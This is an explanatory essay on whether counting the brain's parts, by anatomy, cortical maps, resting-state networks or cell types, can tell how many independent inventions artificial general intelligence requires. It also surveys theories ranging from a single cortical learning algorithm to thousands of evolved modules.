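# Can the brain's parts tell us how many independent components general intelligence needs?

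## What is being counted, and the inference from brain to number

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work people can do, though there is no agreed test for it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure with psychologists' test batteries for people, adapted for machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions, objects that this definition doesn't specify whether good performance counts when a system shows it only in response to a prompt. Most definitions use people as the standard. Gil and Selman (2019) gave the usual reason in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, which is that nothing else, living or artificial, had yet matched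 human intelligence for versatility.

Some forecasts of AGI depend on how many separate things researchers still have to invent. That number is unknown, but one way to guess it is to count the parts of the brain, the only working example of general intelligence. By this reasoning, if the brain has k parts, AGI should take about k inventions, minus those researchers have already made. This inference treats several different kinds of thing, including brain parts and inventions, as if they were interchangeable.

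### When the number of missing ideas matters

A forecast is hardware-limited when the ideas are available before the hardware, so the amount of computing power sets the date. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) summarises an older argument that is close to this kind of forecast. In that argument, processing power beyond the brain's becomes cheap within several decades, the software follows within another two decades, and human-level AI probably arrives before 2060. The argument does not use a list of missing ideas to reach this date.

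A forecast is software-limited when adequate hardware arrives first and the date depends on the missing ideas. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, gave a reason to expect this: the algorithmic inventions AI needs may be very rare, and extra researchers may not produce them much sooner. For example, 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot do better than 1,000 people working for ten.

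Since AGI needs both hardware and ideas, its date is the later of two dates:

T = max(T_hardware, T_ideas)

The number of missing components affects only T_ideas. Suppose, purely for illustration, that adequate hardware arrives in 2040. If three ideas are missing and researchers find them by 2030, the date is 2040. If six are missing and the search lasts until 2036, the date is still 2040. Only when the search runs past 2040 does a longer list of missing ideas push the date back. (The formula simplifies a little, because better hardware also speeds up some of the research.)

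### Four things that share one number

Memory for events, which a person uses to recall where they parked this morning, shows that counting "parts" can mean counting any of four different things.

| What someone might count | What it is | In the case of memory for events |
|---|---|---|
| Brain parts | Pieces of the brain that a stated criterion marks off, such as anatomy, connections, cell types or activity | The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe; people who lose it on both sides form almost no lasting memories of new events |
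| Abilities | Things a mind or machine can do, as tests measure them | Recalling what happened, where and when |
| Components | Mechanisms that someone has to invent before anyone can build AGI | A store that keeps an experience after a single exposure and finds it again from a partial cue |
| Research insights | Ideas that make a component possible | That a system can find a record by its similarity to the present situation, without an exact address |

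Counts of abilities are the easiest to find. Hendrycks and colleagues list ten broad ones, starting from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built over a century using factor analysis. This statistical method groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. Their list places memory for events under the broad ability of long-term memory storage, as a narrow skill alongside story recall and movie recall. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also split general intelligence into ten parts, which they call cognitive faculties.

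The match between the two tens is weak evidence that ten is the right number, because the same tradition of testing yields different totals depending on how finely one groups abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) starts from a list of 16 broad human abilities. A list of ten domains for machines leaves out six physical or sensory abilities and splits long-term memory into storage and retrieval. The paper then reduces those ten domains to two dimensions.

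A test score shows whether a system can do something, but not how. The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test, which they also call "core cognitive components", may therefore not correspond to ten things to build. In their 2025 results, GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest main model, scored zero on long-term memory storage. One missing mechanism would explain that score, but so would three, or a familiar one that nobody had yet added to the model.

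Abilities and components do not correspond one to one. A common way to give memory to a large language model (a system that learns to produce text from enormous quantities of it) is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to its input before it answers. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, cites it as a simple memory addition that reduces made-up answers. This one mechanism could support recall of events, exact recall of a text and recall of a user's preferences, which would be three entries on a list of abilities. One ability can also have several possible mechanisms. An assistant may "remember" last week's conversation because engineers kept the whole transcript in its input, because a search fetched the relevant lines, or because further training altered the model.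 AGI might need only one of these three mechanisms.

Insights do not correspond one-to-one with components either. In attention, a system compares a query with a set of keys and blends the associated values according to how well each key fits. Attention is the core of the transformer, the design behind most language models, and Salatiello describes it as one way to combine the outputs of separate modules. Searching a document store by similarity is closely related, so one insight is used in three places. Memory for events, by contrast, may require several insights: how to store something new without damaging old knowledge, how to choose which moments to store, and how to find them later.

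### What it means for components to be independent

Two components are independent (or orthogonal) when inventing one neither supplies the other nor makes it much easier to invent. The research effort needed to invent component A from present knowledge is written c(A), and the effort that remains once component B exists is written c(A|B). A and B are independent when c(A|B) is close to c(A) and c(B|A) is close to c(B). Inventing both then takes about c(A) + c(B), so it is fair to count them as two. If c(A|B) is close to zero, B supplies A, so only B has to be invented. A whole-number count is a poor fit for the cases in between, such as when B makes A half as hard to invent.

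Components are independent in this sense if each requires its own invention, and a finished system can be a poor guide to whether they do. A car's front brakes can fail while its rear brakes still work, but braking only had to be invented once. Similarly, a machine could keep events and facts in separate stores, and an engineer could delete either without affecting the other, yet both might rest on the single idea of searching by similarity. So when damage to one part of the brain abolishes one ability and spares another, it shows that the two are separate in the adult brain, but not that an engineer would need two ideas to reproduce them.

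Even when components are independent, the effort of building them adds up only if researchers can tell when each one works. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962), an economist and one of the founders of AI research, imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who learns nothing until the door opens must try, on average, half of the 100¹⁰ combinations, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, and the expected number of trials falls to 10 × 50 = 500. Simon was writing about problem solving in general. Applied to AGI, his example suggests that building k components takes about k times the effort of building one if researchers can tell when each works. If a good event memory looked useless until planning and language were also in place, the effort could be far greater.

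### When counting parts makes sense

The same essay by Simon contains the best-known account of when a complex system has countable parts. He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible, while those inside each subsystem are generally stronger. As a result, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in an aggregate way, so an observer can ignore their inner detail.

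His illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ widely. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to follow temperatures throughout the building. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

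The mathematical description is a table of rates r_ij, where r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours separated by a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. Simon's drawing has eight cubicles in three rooms. We can count the parts by choosing a threshold and treating two cubicles as one part whenever the rate between them exceeds it. A threshold between the small and large rates gives three parts, one above all the rates gives eight, and one below them all gives a single part. Three is the natural answer because the large rates are much larger than the small ones. If heat passed through the room walls as easily as through the partitions within rooms, no threshold would give three parts.

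Counting the parts of a brain also depends on that gap. Simon thought most systems in nature had it to some degree, though he called the point at which an investigator stops dividing "somewhat arbitrary". He also noted that in most physical and biological systems, things that interact strongly lie close together, so an investigator can find the parts by looking, but that nerve cells can interact strongly and specifically over long distances. A patch of brain may therefore belong more with a distant patch than with the tissue beside it.

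Raising or lowering the threshold changes how coarse the division is. The project level is coarse and matters most for planning research. Each piece at this level is large enough for its own research programme, as vision, language and memory are. To give an idea of the scale, Gil and Selman proposed national centres for pivotal areas of AI research, with a decade of funding to support on the order of 100 faculty and 500 students.

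### The inference, premise by premise

Salatiello comes close to the inference in print, with the proposal that researchers identify the functional modules the brain uses for particular tasks and build counterparts in AI systems. One of the examples is that memory and language depend on distinct systems in the brain. This is advice about design, and it comes without a count of inventions. To get a count, someone has to add further claims:

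1. The brain has k parts.
2. Each part does a separable job.
3. Each job needs its own invention.
4. AGI needs nothing else.
5. Therefore AGI needs k inventions.

The claim that the brain has k parts fails if there is no single correct count. Published divisions of the brain range from a few large networks to hundreds of small areas, and Salatiello reports no consensus on which level of analysis best captures the principles behind human intelligence. Anyone who picks one criterion, such as cell types, also needs a reason to think that parts divided this way correspond to separate inventions.

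For each part to do a separable job, jobs and parts must match one to one. They don't match if one job is spread over many parts, or if one part does many jobs. For example, neuroscientists link the hippocampus to both navigation and remembering events, so either these are the same job or the hippocampus does two.

Counting the brain's jobs can give too high or too low a number for the inventions AGI still needs. The number is too high if a few kinds of mechanism recur throughout the brain, much as twenty amino acids, in Simon's example, make up the whole variety of proteins. It is also too high if one procedure produces many parts. Simon distinguished blueprints, which describe a thing as it is, from recipes, which describe how to produce it. A map of the brain is a blueprint, so it can show many parts even if the recipe for producing them is short. This could happen through learned specialisation,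 in which training produces a division of labour that the system's designer did not build in. Salatiello, who calls this emergent modularity, points to circuits inside language models that help them learn from examples in a prompt, and observes that reasoning appears to emerge from training without a dedicated module. The number would also be too high if researchers had already solved some of the jobs, or if AGI could do without them, as it can do without control of breathing. It would be too low if a single job, such as remembering events, took several inventions.

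Finally, AGI would need more than the parts if making them work together required a further idea. Gil and Selman treated the principles for combining modular AI capabilities as a separate research priority, and those principles need not correspond to any brain part. A list of parts also leaves out the process that made them. Evolution supplied the rules by which a brain wires itself, and childhood supplied years of experience. If engineers have to invent a substitute for either, that invention is in addition to the k.

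## How the brain is divided, and why the counts differ

To say that the brain has k parts, we need a rule for where one part ends and the next begins. Neuroscientists divide the brain by visible anatomy, by how cells are layered, by which regions are active together, or by which genes each cell uses. Their totals range from seven to more than 3,000. Most of this spread comes from the choice of rule rather than from measurement error, since several of the maps gave similar results when researchers checked them on new people or new samples.

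### Gross structures

The oldest method divides the brain into parts that an anatomist can tell apart by eye, in a dissection or on a scan. The largest is the cerebral cortex, the folded sheet that covers the two hemispheres. The cerebellum, below it at the back, helps coordinate movement. The hippocampus, hypothalamus and basal ganglia lie deeper inside. The hypothalamus regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones, and the basal ganglia help select actions and form habits.

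Even at this scale, the total depends on where the anatomist stops dividing. The basal ganglia, for example, can count as one part, four or eight. *Cortico-subcortical converging organization at rest*, a study of activity across the brain, uses nine structures: the cortex, the cerebellum and seven regions beneath the cortex. It leaves out the hypothalamus and brainstem. Four of the seven regions belong to the basal ganglia. Johansen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia*, sampled eight basal ganglia structures, splitting one of those four in two and adding three more.

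The brainstem, which controls breathing, heartbeat and sleep, usually counts as one structure too. Researchers in India have mapped more than 200 cell clusters and nerve pathways inside it, according to the Turkish news report *Hindistan'da araştırmacılar, beyin kökünün 3 boyutlu en detaylı atlasını oluşturdu* (Asan, 2026).

### Dividing the cortex by its layers or its folds

Apart from its folds, the cortex looks much the same all over to the naked eye, so early anatomists divided it with a microscope. The German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann published the best-known map in 1909. He stained thin slices of brain to show the cell bodies, which lie in layers, and drew a border where the thickness or density of the layers changed. In the primary visual area, for example, the layer that receives visual input is unusually thick. Brodmann's numbers run to 52, though his human map skips several.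 *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex* (Glasser, Coalson and colleagues, 2016) gives his total as about 50 areas per hemisphere.

Brodmann's numbers are still in use. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* traces names such as "area 4" on the 2016 map back to him. The weakness of his method is that one person has to find changes by eye, and the changes are often subtle.

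Other atlases divide the cortex by its folds, which any brain scan shows. *Understanding the impact of preprocessing pipelines on neuroimaging cortical surface analyses* uses two such atlases, one with 31 regions per hemisphere and one with 74. The second has more regions because it describes the ridges and grooves in more detail. But folds are poor evidence of where one area ends. Glasser and colleagues found that folds and areas line up closely only in regions that handle early sensory processing, such as the primary visual area.

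### How Glasser and colleagues drew 180 areas

Glasser and colleagues wanted borders that did not depend on a single property of the tissue. They used scans of 449 healthy adults aged 22 to 35 from the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-imaging study, and measured four properties across the cortex:

- **Architecture:** the thickness of the cortex and its content of myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres.
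- **Function:** how strongly each spot responds during seven tasks, one of which involves listening to stories.
- **Connectivity:** which other spots have activity that rises and falls in step with it while the person rests.
- **Topography:** orderly layouts, such as the map of the visual field in the visual cortex.

They then went through six steps:

1. They aligned the brains with one another. They matched the folds only loosely, then matched patterns of myelin and resting activity, which follow the areas more closely.
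2. They averaged the measurements of 210 people and kept a second group of 210, with no relatives in the first, for checking. The remaining 29 people helped to test the software.
3. For each averaged map, a computer calculated how steeply the values changed from point to point. Places of steep change form ridges, and each ridge is a candidate border.
4. Two neuroanatomists, Glasser and Van Essen, accepted a border where ridges from at least two independent maps coincided. They also looked for a similar ridge in the other hemisphere, threw out ridges that scanning errors could explain, and required a clear and statistically significant difference between the two sides. Nearly all the borders met all these criteria.
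5. An algorithm adjusted each hand-drawn line to fit the measurements better.
6. They tested the borders on the second group.

In that test, 96% of the borders showed large differences in at least two of four kinds of measurement: thickness, myelin, activity during tasks and activity at rest. The team also trained a program to recognise each area by its combination of properties. It detected 96.6% of the areas in individual members of the second group.

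Area 55b, a small patch towards the front of the brain, shows how the criteria work together. It contains little myelin, whereas its neighbours above and below have a moderate amount and the motor cortex behind it has a lot. It also responds strongly to stories, and its connections differ from those of its surroundings. Its position and shape vary between people. In 89% of the first group, area 55b in the left hemisphere lay between two areas linked to eye movements. In 4% it had shifted upwards, and in 6% the two neighbours had merged and split it in two.

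The number 180 also depends on decisions about what to count. Glasser and colleagues identified five zones for different parts of the body in the strip of cortex that handles touch and movement, but called them "subareas", which kept the total down. They think 180 is probably a lower bound, because some areas may be split further with finer data, and they describe their map as "one of many important levels of granularity in brain organization".

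Another decision matters more for counting components. Glasser and colleagues treat two distant patches as different areas even when they have similar architecture, respond to the same tasks and belong to the same network. This makes sense for a map, which has to show where things are. But two patches that match on every measured property may be copies of one mechanism that an engineer would have to invent only once.

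The criteria also do not require neighbouring areas to have different functions. A border can qualify because myelin and connectivity change there, even if responses to the seven tasks do not. When Glasser and colleagues retrained their program without any task data, it still detected 96.4% of the areas in the second group. Later users of the map sometimes assume that each area has its own function. *Genetic control of dynamic brain network reconfiguration during working memory*, for example, treats each region as "a distinct functional unit of the brain". Evidence for that has to come from other sources, such as the abilities people lose when the region is damaged.

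### How the same data give both 7 and 17 networks

In *The organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity* (2011), Yeo, Krienen and colleagues used a rule that allows distant patches of cortex to belong to the same part. They scanned 1,000 adults aged 18 to 35 who lay still with their eyes open. The scans tracked changes in blood flow and oxygen, which indirectly reflect nerve activity.

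For each of 18,715 points on the cortex, Yeo and colleagues calculated how closely its activity rose and fell with activity at 1,175 reference points. They kept the strongest 10% of these correlations for each person and averaged the results across people. This gave every point a profile of the reference points it tends to be active with. Two points belong to the same network if their profiles are similar, wherever they are in the cortex.

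A clustering program then sorted the points into networks. The user has to set the number of groups, K, in advance. The program starts by putting the points into K groups at random, then moves them between groups until the profiles within each group agree as well as possible. It can return seven networks, seventeen or thirty, depending on K, so Yeo and colleagues needed a way to choose K.

Yeo and colleagues chose the number of clusters, K, by testing how stable the results were. They repeatedly split the points at random into two sets, clustered each set separately, and measured how well the result for one predicted the result for the other. Predictions generally get worse as K rises, but they were better at 7, 10, 12 and 17 than at the numbers on either side, so all four passed the test. The team concentrated on 7 as a coarse division and 17 as a fine one, and wrote that they did not know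 "if there is a single correct answer".

Several values of K can be stable for the same data. Suppose dots on a page form five tight clumps, two on the left and three on the right. With K = 2 the program separates left from right, and with K = 5 it finds the five clumps, each time it runs. With K = 3, it has to split one of the sides, and several ways of doing so are almost equally good, so the answer changes from run to run. Two and five are both stable because the dots form groups at two scales. Simon's building, with its three rooms and eight cubicles, is also grouped at two scales.

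Researchers often treat the 17 networks as subdivisions of the 7, as *Longitudinal maturation of resting state networks* does to make its results easier to interpret. The clustering doesn't guarantee this, because it is solved separately for each number of networks. *Heritability and cross-species comparisons of human cortical functional organization asymmetry* uses a different scheme, which groups Glasser's areas into 12 networks. A related family of atlases comes in versions with 100 to 1,000 regions, and *Auditory inputs modulate intrinsic neuronal timescales during sleep* groups the regions of the 1,000-region version into the original seven networks.

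The seven networks are an imperfect guide to the project level, although they may seem about the right size for it. They are usually named visual, somatomotor (touch and movement), dorsal attention, ventral attention, limbic, control and default mode, so language and memory have no network of their own. The networks also cover only the cortex, which leaves out the cerebellum and basal ganglia. Yeo and colleagues warn that the correlations used to define the networks can reflect indirect connections and can change with recent experience or the current task.

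### Thousands of cell types

The largest counts come from sorting cells by the genes they use. Researchers extract cell nuclei from donated brains, read the RNA in each nucleus to see which genes are active, and group cells with similar patterns. The count depends on how finely they divide the cells, as it does with networks.

The most cited atlas of the whole adult human brain is by Kimberly Siletti and colleagues. The Allen Institute's *Human whole-brain transcriptomic cell type atlas (Kimberly Siletti)*, the public release of the data, sorts more than three million cells at three levels of detail. The cells came from over 100 places in three brains and fall into 31 "superclusters" at the top level, according to *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022 (NeuroRNA)*, a conference report. The two lower levels have 461 clusters and more than 3,300 types, according to Axios' *New brain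 map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023).

The brainstem and hypothalamus have many more types of neuron than the cortex, which is a problem for using cell types to count components. The cortex is essential to language and planning, while the brainstem and hypothalamus control much of what keeps the body alive, a job AGI does not need to do. If each type of neuron stood for one invention, the parts of the brain that matter least to AGI would account for more inventions than the cortex.

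Cell types also do not correspond neatly to areas. Jorstad (2023) compared eight areas of the human cortex and found many of the same types in all of them, and some types only in certain areas. The primary visual area was the most distinctive, with its own types of neuron in the thickened input layer. So the cortex can have many areas by Glasser's rule even though those areas contain largely the same kinds of cell, but this does not show whether they also run the same algorithm.

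Newer work on the basal ganglia uses far more cells but sorts them at several levels of detail. Johansen and colleagues sorted 1.8 million nuclei from humans, macaques and marmosets into 4 neighbourhoods, 12 classes, 36 subclasses and 61 groups. One of the groups was new. Earlier studies probably missed it because it makes up only about 1% of the medium spiny neurons, the most common neurons in the basal ganglia. More data can therefore raise the count even when the criterion stays the same.

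The choice of genes also matters. When Johansen and colleagues compared medium spiny neurons using all the genes they could match across species, the main split was between cells from the upper and lower parts of the striatum, the largest structure in the basal ganglia. When they compared the same cells using only the genes for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off, the main split was between cells with one type of dopamine receptor and cells with another.

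Some of the variation between cells has no natural breaks. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026), from the international consortium BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network, describes both distinct cell types and gradual variation. Infobae's *Crearon el mayor mapa de una región del cerebro* (2026) gives an example from the consortium's work: six zones of the human striatum, each with its own mixture of cells but no sharp anatomical borders. The consortium is extending its classification to the rest of the brain, which its organisers expect to take another two to three years, according to *Учёные составили единый атлас 25,5 млн клеток мозга* (2026), a Russian news report. The finished classification will give researchers shared names for cell types, but if it follows the basal ganglia atlas, it will still have several levels, each with its own count of cell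 types.

### What the counts mean for the first premise

| Criterion | Count | What the count means |
|---|---|---|
| Visible anatomy | 9 in *Cortico-subcortical converging organization at rest*, more if the anatomist divides further | Large structures that can be told apart by eye |
| Folds of the cortex | 31 or 74 per hemisphere | Regions bounded by ridges and grooves |
| Cell layering (Brodmann) | About 50 per hemisphere | Patches of cortex whose layers look alike under a microscope |
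| Architecture, function, connectivity and topography (Glasser and colleagues) | 180 per hemisphere, probably a lower bound | Patches that differ from their neighbours in at least two ways |
| Shared patterns of resting activity (Yeo and colleagues) | 7 or 17, with 10 and 12 also stable | Sets of regions, often far apart, with similar connections |
| Gene activity, whole human brain (Siletti and colleagues) | 31, 461 or more than 3,300 | Kinds of cell, each of which may occur in many places |
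| Gene activity, basal ganglia only (Johansen and colleagues) | 4, 12, 36 or 61 | Kinds of cell at four levels of detail |

These totals count different things, so they can all be correct, just as a hospital can have different numbers of rooms, departments and professions. Areas are like rooms, because each has one location. Networks are like departments, whose members may work on different floors. Cell types are like professions, since nurses work in nearly every department. None of the three hospital counts measures how many medical discoveries the hospital relies on.

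Comparisons between species show how easily a count can mislead. *Heritability and cross-species comparisons* uses a map of the macaque monkey's cortex with 91 areas per hemisphere. People have fewer cortical areas than macaques by Brodmann's count of about 50, but about twice as many by Glasser's count of 180. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* divides the mouse brain into 5,322 clusters, compared with about 3,300 in the human atlas. But the mouse atlas used more cells, about four million, and each team made its own choices about how finely to divide them, so the higher count doesn't show that a mouse's intelligence takes more inventions than a person's.

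Some divisions of the brain have much better support than others. Glasser's borders held up in a second group of people, Yeo's networks held up when the team split its 1,000 people into two halves, and the 61 groups of cells recur in three primate species. These tests show that a border is real and that other researchers can find it again, but a count of components requires evidence that the tissue on each side works by a different mechanism, which the tests don't provide.

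Defining a part by its connections does not give a single count either. Salatiello defines parts this way, much as Simon did, and finds modules in the brain at the level of single neurons, small circuits, cortical areas and whole networks. To choose among these levels, a forecaster would have to know which of them corresponds to separate mechanisms, and anatomy does not show that.

The first premise is therefore true only relative to a criterion for dividing the brain. Someone who uses k = 7 in the inference assumes that each network needs one invention, and someone who uses k = 180 assumes that each cortical area does.

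## Estimates that start from the brain: from one learning rule to hundreds of modules

We need a theory of what each part of the brain computes to choose among the counts from brain maps. The leading theories range from one learning procedure for the whole cortex to thousands of specialised programs. Most of the theorists wanted to explain the brain and had no interest in forecasting AGI. Few said how many inventions their theory would require, so we usually have to infer the number.

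### One learning procedure for the cortex

The lowest estimate goes back to Vernon Mountcastle, an American neurophysiologist. In 1957 he published recordings from the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. When he pushed an electrode straight down, the cells along its path all responded to the same kind of stimulus, such as the bending of hairs or the movement of a joint. When he pushed it in at a slant, the kind of stimulus changed abruptly from one block of cells to the next. He called these blocks columns. In 1978 he argued that columns throughout the cortex are versions of one basic circuit, and that visual and motor areas do different jobs because they connect to different places. His argument implies one component for the cortex, though he was not trying to count components.

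Jeff Hawkins, the computer engineer who co-founded Palm, turned the idea into a plan for building AI. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, he proposed that the common circuit memorises sequences and predicts what comes next. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he estimated that the human cortex has about 150,000 columns and argued that each learns its own models of objects. On his view, the columns count as only one component because they all share the same circuit.

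Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, extended this view to the whole brain. In his account, the brain starts with a rough prior (an initial bias towards some models of the world over others), a built-in measure of what is good for the animal, and a general procedure for learning. It has to learn nearly everything else, including planning and language. He divides it into six main subsystems:

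- The neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex, is a set of general-purpose processors.
- The cerebellum is a simpler set of processors, used mainly for movement.
- The thalamus, which lies below the cortex, relays signals.
- The hippocampus and its neighbours work rather like a database.
- The amygdala and related areas estimate how good or bad things are.
- The basal ganglia control which parts of the cortex pass information to which others.

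Cannell counts six subsystems, a number he calls very rough. The implied number of components is one if the learning procedure is the only hard part, and about six if each subsystem needs its own design.

Some of Cannell's evidence is weaker than he suggests. Many different learning algorithms develop cortex-like features when researchers train them on suitable sights or sounds, so finding such features in two areas of the cortex doesn't show that both areas use the same algorithm. Yet Cannell calls this result a computational proof that the cortex uses a single algorithm. He also points to deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks, which by 2015 led most of the main AI benchmarks with simple training procedures. A commenter on the essay replied that these networks needed far more data than people do, which suggests that people start with more built in.

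### Three kinds of learning

The neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed in 1999 that three large brain structures each learn in a different way. The cerebellum does supervised learning, in which a signal shows how far each output was from the correct one. The basal ganglia do reinforcement learning, guided only by how much reward follows an action. The cortex does unsupervised learning, which finds regularities in its input without either signal.

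Doya classified the structures by how they learn because the tasks they support overlap. Evidence was growing that the cerebellum and basal ganglia, long associated with movement, also contribute to thought.

The evidence is strongest for the basal ganglia. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine cells, which send signals to the basal ganglia, while monkeys learned that a cue meant juice was coming. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the cue, and if the juice failed to come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. This is how the error signal behaves in temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that computer scientists had already developed:

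δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(s) is the future reward the learner expected in its previous situation, V(s′) is what it expects in the new one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Unexpected juice makes δ positive. Once the cue predicts juice, the cue raises V, so δ is positive at the cue and near zero when the juice comes. If no juice comes, r is zero and δ is negative.

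Doya counted three kinds of learning, but he did not say that AGI needs three inventions. Three would be far too low a count of the missing components. Computer scientists already had working examples of all three kinds in 1999, so if AGI needed nothing else, there would have been nothing left to invent. Each kind covers many algorithms. "Unsupervised learning", for example, describes what information a learner gets, but not how it finds regularities in language or in moving images.

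### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, instead asks which parts of the brain are useless until they have learned something. His answer in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised in 2026) is the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, which he defines broadly enough to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. Together they make up over 90% of the brain's volume, and he calls them the learning subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. He calls it the steering subsystem because it sends the rewards and error signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

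In Byrnes's account, learning from scratch still relies on the genome for the learning algorithms, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. Similarly, engineers choose the design of a new artificial neural network, but its first outputs are random.

Byrnes counts two subsystems, but that count is compatible with almost any number of components. He writes that the cortex could run 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms and still learn from scratch, though he doubts it runs so many. He thinks someone who understood one area of the cortex in detail would be well on the way to understanding all the others, and he expects the striatum and the cerebellum to be similarly uniform. That suggests about three learning algorithms, though the figure is an inference. AGI may need fewer, because some people live independently and hold down jobs without a cerebellum.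 It would also need some steering, but Byrnes thinks a few innate drives, such as curiosity, might be enough.

Byrnes bases one of his arguments for a uniform cortex on its layers. Older regions such as the hippocampus have about three layers and the neocortex has about six, with a fairly smooth series of intermediate forms between them. He argues that we would not expect this if the older regions and the neocortex ran unrelated algorithms. A programmer can gradually shrink or enlarge part of a neural network and have a working learner throughout, but can't turn a sorting program into one that solves logic puzzles through small changes that are each useful.

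Byrnes also argues that a general learning algorithm must be fairly simple. People invented quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing their ancestors faced. An algorithm can learn such a subject by relying on broad regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. He can't see how an elaborate collection of special-purpose tricks could do it. This is a good reason to expect something general in the brain, but it doesn't show that the general part is enough without specialised ones.

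Byrnes's theory also contains far larger numbers. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay that supports the theory, describes his proposal that the learning subsystem contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that each learn to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. One might predict laughter, and another might predict that the animal is about to flee. These predictions could let a learned idea, such as embarrassment in front of an admired colleague, trigger an inborn reaction. There may be hundreds to thousands of these circuits. If they all learn in the same way from different signals, an engineer has to invent the circuit only once. But evolution also had to supply a rule for when to send each signal.

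Cell types offer some support for the division. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) compared the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of neuron types. If the number of types is proportional to Nᵃ, where N is the number of neurons, they propose that a is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. With illustrative exponents of 0.2 and 1.2, a learning region with 100 times as many neurons as another learning region would have about 2.5 times as many types, while a steering region with 100 times as many neurons as another steering region would have about 250 times as many.

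This would explain why the hypothalamus and brainstem have so many more types of neuron than the cortex. Chen and Macosko suggest that evolution enlarges a learning region by adding copies of the same circuit, much as engineers enlarge a neural network, but that each inborn behaviour needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order, timed so that food doesn't enter the airway. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and they used Byrnes's two subsystems to interpret the data, so they did not discover the same division independently. Also, two regions with the same cell types can compute different things if the cells connect differently.

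### A toolkit of different computations

In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) rejected the idea that one circuit explains the cortex. They first argued that almost four decades after Mountcastle's proposal, neuroscientists still did not agree on whether a canonical circuit exists. In a companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, they added that there was little evidence that uniform designs could account for everything the cortex does even in simple mammals, "let alone language and abstract thinking".

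They propose instead that the cortex has a varied set of basic computations, which different areas combine in different ways. Examples include holding something in mind for a few seconds, controlling which signals get through, putting events in order, and binding a value to a variable, as when a listener works out who did what to whom in a sentence. Similarly, every program on a computer processor combines instructions from the same limited set.

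Marcus and colleagues give examples but no total, so "dozens" is an inference from their proposal, though a reasonable one. The computations also might not be independent in the sense that matters for a forecast. For example, a network that holds something in mind by keeping a group of cells active needs only a small change to let another signal switch that activity on and off, so inventing the first mechanism would make the second easier to invent.

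The argument from missing evidence has weakened since 2014. As Byrnes observes, engineers now train one design, the transformer, to produce text, images, music or commands for a robot's motors. A uniform architecture can therefore support very different abilities. It is still an open question whether the cortex has such an architecture, and neuroscientists haven't agreed on what its common circuit would be.

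### Hundreds or thousands of evolved modules

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, gave the highest estimate. In 1995 they compared the mind to a confederation of "hundreds or thousands" of computers, which they call modules. In their account, each module is dedicated to a problem that ancestral hunter-gatherers faced, such as recognising faces, choosing a mate or watching for predators.

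They argued that a general learner would be too slow and would lack a usable measure of success. A creature with ten options at each of six steps has a million possible courses of action, too many to try before it starves. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but an animal can't learn from that result because it comes too late. It needs more immediate standards, and these differ between problems such as choosing food and choosing a mate.

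Different standards may not require separate programs. In Byrnes's account, many innate signals can provide the standards while a few learning algorithms do the learning. Asterisk makes the same point about timing, and suggests that evolution built in earlier rewards, such as those for food, warmth, play and exploration. So the two sides can agree that evolution supplied hundreds of specific things and still disagree about whether these include the methods for thinking about each subject.

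Cosmides's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people have to say which cards they must turn over to check whether a rule such as "if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other" is false. Fewer than a quarter get it right. But 65% to 80% get it right when a rule with the same logical form concerns a social exchange, such as "if you take the benefit, you must pay the cost", and the task is to catch cheats. Cosmides concluded that people have a module for detecting cheats. Critics replied that the social version makes it more obvious which cases are relevant. Even if Cosmides is right about how adults reason, the puzzle can't show whether the skill evolved or people learned it from years of dealing with one another.

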